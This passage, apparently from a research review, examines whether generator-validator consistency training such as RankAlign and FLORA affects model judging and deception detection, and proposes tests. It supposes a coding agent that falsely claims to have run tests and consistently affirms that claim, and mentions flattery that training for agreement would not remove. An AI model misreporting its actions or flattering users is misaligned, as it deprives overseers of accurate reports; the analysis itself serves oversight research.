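The seven methods do not include consistency fine-tuning, RankAlign or FLORA. Self-rewarding is the closest, but this version trains the model on every response, including those it scored low, with the score written in front. Any risk to the generator-validator methods therefore has to be inferred. If a generator flatters the user and its validator approves of the flattery, the two already agree, so training only for agreement would not be expected to remove the flattery.

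### Judging other models and detecting deception

None of these papers tests whether RankAlign or FLORA makes a model better at detecting deception or at judging outputs in the evaluations where developers use model judges. The closest evidence comes from FLORA's validators, which mostly judged answers from other models. But Rodriguez and colleagues also trained these validators on correct verdicts, so the validators' gains in accuracy may not have come from closer agreement.

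RankAlign might make a model a worse judge. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite earlier studies in which language models acting as judges systematically favored their own text, or text in a familiar style. RankAlign trains the validator to favor answers to which the generator assigns higher probability, including the kind the model would have written itself. This could easily strengthen the bias, but nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

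A model's generator and validator can agree even when the model is deceptive. Suppose a coding agent edits a program without running the tests. When asked what it did after the last edit, it answers that it ran them, and when asked whether that is true, it answers yes. The two answers agree, and only the record of its actions shows that both are false. Pres and colleagues' argument about oversight is therefore more persuasive for training that compares a model's statements with such records than for training that compares two of its statements with each other.

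Training an agent not to contradict itself could make it harder to oversee. If the agent learns to give the same false account every time, the overseer can no longer use contradictions as a warning sign. Similarly, consistency fine-tuning removed most of the disagreement that could have flagged wrong trivia answers.

Researchers could test part of this with the design from *Verification Mirage*. They would have several models judge their own and one another's wrong answers, train each model with RankAlign, and repeat the test. If a model's odds of accepting its own errors rose relative to its odds of accepting other models' errors, the training would have made its validator less independent. To test the effect on detecting deception, they could plant false statements in an agent's reports, record what the agent actually did, and count how many of them the validator catches before and after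 training.
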